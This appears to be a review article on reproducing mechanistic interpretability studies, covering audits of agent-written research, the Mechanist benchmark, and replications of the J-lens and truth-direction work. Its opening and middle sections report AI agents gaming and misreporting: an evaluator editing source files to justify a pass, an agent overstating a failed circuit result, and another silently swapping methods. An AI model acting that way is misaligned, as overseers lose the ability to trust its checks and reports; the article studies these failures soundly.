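The human-written studies in the audit included ROME, whose repository code used a different key from its formula in two places. This mismatch could have served as a known-answer test for MechEvalAgent, but Bai and colleagues do not mention whether the tool detected it.

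The evaluator can introduce its own errors. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, and stricter instructions did not entirely stop this. It also sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy and run unchanged.

### Do agents make more mistakes than people?

The audit found similar pass rates for human and agent studies:

| Studies | Checks passed | Studies that passed the check on statistical uncertainty |
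|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 78.9% | 60% |
| Agent, repeating known results | 75.0% | 0% |
| Agent, open questions | 75.7% | 0% |

Most of the gap comes from the last column. The list has about 20 checks, so a 60-point difference on one of them changes the average by about three points. On the remaining checks, the agents did about as well as the people.

This is still a weak comparison. The human studies examined published projects with larger codebases, while the agent studies examined unedited output on tasks the auditors had chosen. The agents also date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

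The agents did tend to overstate their results. One of them looked for the circuit that lets a model produce the name Mary in sentences like the one about the milk. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent wrote in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result from its training data. A reader can catch this mistake because the number is in the report, but an agent that expects a certain answer may also stop looking for bugs once it gets that answer.

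Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tested agents on 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system received a paper's claim, but not the paper or its code, and had to design an experiment to test it. The researchers compared their own system, Mechanist, with Claude Code and with AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Three human experts scored each attempt on four aspects:

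| Aspect | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

These scores were about 9 to 13% higher than Claude Code's and 31 to 38% higher than AI Scientist's. The execution score covers whether a system silently used a smaller data set or fewer models than the task specified. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, but it describes a similar case. In a steering experiment that called for Recursive Feature Machines, Claude Code used Contrastive Activation Addition instead. Both methods produce a vector that can be added to the model's activations, so the rest of the code would run either way.

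Wang and colleagues designed the system, the test and the scoring criteria, so an independent comparison might be less favourable to Mechanist. Two language models used as judges also ranked it first, but by smaller margins. The criteria reward a result that agrees with the original paper, or a plausible explanation for disagreeing with it, so an agent that repeats an error in the original could score well.

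The paper itself is inconsistent about which model was used in one experiment. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, then trained a "student" on the teacher's safe-looking answers. The teacher is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. The difference matters because the standard version of this experiment starts both models from the same base model. The discrepancy may be only a writing error.

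### When two pipelines disagree

Repeating a study by hand can also leave it unclear who made a mistake. Bayat Makou and colleagues used their Murano library to repeat part of Sam Marks and Max Tegmark's study of how LLaMA-2-13B represents truth. The method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding the resulting vector to a false statement's activations should make the model more likely to call the statement true. On a scale where 1 means the vector closes the whole gap between false and true statements, the original effect was 0.85 and Murano's was 0.88. Subtracting the vector from the activations for true statements gave 0.97 originally and 0.98 with Murano.

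The probe results agreed less closely. Across 24 pairs of accuracy figures, the largest difference was 10.53 percentage points. Chance could explain this if the test sets were small. If the two studies had tested probes with about 90% accuracy on different sets of 100 statements each, the largest of 24 differences would typically be about 9 points. With 1,000 statements each, it would be about 3 points.

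A probe can also lose accuracy while the direction it uses stays correct. Suppose the probe's scores for true and false statements form two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them classifies 93.3% of the statements correctly. If the threshold moves by one standard deviation, accuracy falls to 84.3%. The intervention uses no threshold, so its result would not change. The close match in the interventions is therefore good evidence that both studies found nearly the same direction, but it is little help in deciding which probe accuracies are right.

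When a reproduction disagrees with the original study, either pipeline could be faulty. Suppose each has a 20% chance of a fault, independently of the other, and the disagreement shows that at least one is faulty. The probability of at least one fault is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the chance that the original is faulty rises to 0.2/0.36, or 56%. The chance is the same for the reproduction, and there is an 11% chance that both are faulty. These figures are too high if the two studies simply used different settings. To find the cause, someone would have to change one setting at a time until one pipeline produced the other's numbers, as Marks did with text length in the dispute over Bloom's SAEs.

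Murano's other reproduction, of the circuit for the sentence about John and Mary, was also mixed. Besides the name mover heads, the circuit includes S-inhibition heads, which influence what the name movers attend to. Disrupting this influence had the expected effect on two of the three name movers, but for the third it slightly raised the model's preference for the correct name. Bayat Makou and colleagues report this as a partial match and do not present their case studies as a test of reproducibility.

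### When a replication finds nothing

A failed replication can also have a fault, or test something that the original never claimed. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is meant to show what a model is thinking about before it says so. It extends the logit lens with a matrix J for each layer. This matrix estimates how a small change in an activation h would affect the final layer at the same position and later ones, averaged over many texts. The J-lens then calculates

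softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the output matrix. If J changes nothing, this is the ordinary logit lens.

An amateur researcher, who used AI to help write the code, tested the J-lens on GPT-2. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. A simple coding error is unlikely to explain this, because the code passed two strong checks. With J set to do nothing, it matched the logit lens exactly, and its estimates of the effect of small changes agreed with direct measurements.

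The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. Anthropic's researchers had already reported that the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at this, which they called "a feature rather than a defect". The failed replication agrees with the original paper on that measure. The J-lens also lost a second test, on tokens up to five places further ahead. This test is closer to the lens's purpose, but Anthropic's main evidence concerned ideas that the model uses without writing them down.

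To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to identify the country as France. Anthropic's researchers tested whether the J-lens finds such intermediate steps, and whether replacing one with another changes the answer. The J-lens did better than the logit lens on both tests.

The amateur researcher also found a false success. With all but the largest 1% of the entries in J set to zero, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top prediction was always one of nine common tokens, such as a comma. It scored well by predicting frequent tokens, and the researcher noticed this only after reading the output.

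*Small models have a global workspace* (2026) comes closer to repeating the original test. Its author ran Anthropic's code unmodified on five small models and swapped the intermediate step in questions that each model had answered correctly:

| Model | Swaps that changed the answer as predicted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 of 28 |
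| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 18 of 37 |

The author concludes that GPT-2 lacks the structure that the J-lens is meant to detect. Low ability alone doesn't explain the result, because Qwen3-0.6B answered only 9% of the questions correctly, about the same as GPT-2 small, yet some of its swaps worked. Still, with no successes in 22 attempts, the true success rate in GPT-2 could be as high as 13%.

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports that he and two colleagues reproduced several of the findings in a larger replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. A coding agent implemented the work "pretty well" from the paper, but Nanda strongly recommends checking such code and reading some of its results. The team left out the first four tokens of each text because those tokens had very large activations. Leaving out early tokens may matter even more for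 GPT-2. When the amateur researcher left out the first 32, the J-lens's average rank for the correct token in early layers improved from 8,320 to 408, although the J-lens still performed worse than the logit lens.

A null result in GPT-2 would not refute a claim about a newer model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied previous-token attention heads in four sizes of Pythia, with nine training runs for each size. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, but their positions in the network varied, especially between sizes. Researchers who look for a mechanism at the same layer in another model can therefore miss it.

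To find out whether GPT-2 or the lens caused the swaps to fail, a researcher could repeat them with vectors from another method, such as the average difference between activations for two countries. If those swaps change the answer, GPT-2 does use the intermediate step and the J-lens is missing it. If they also fail, GPT-2 probably answers these questions some other way, although a bug in the swapping code could have the same effect. Running that code on a Qwen3 model where swaps are known to work would help rule out a bug.
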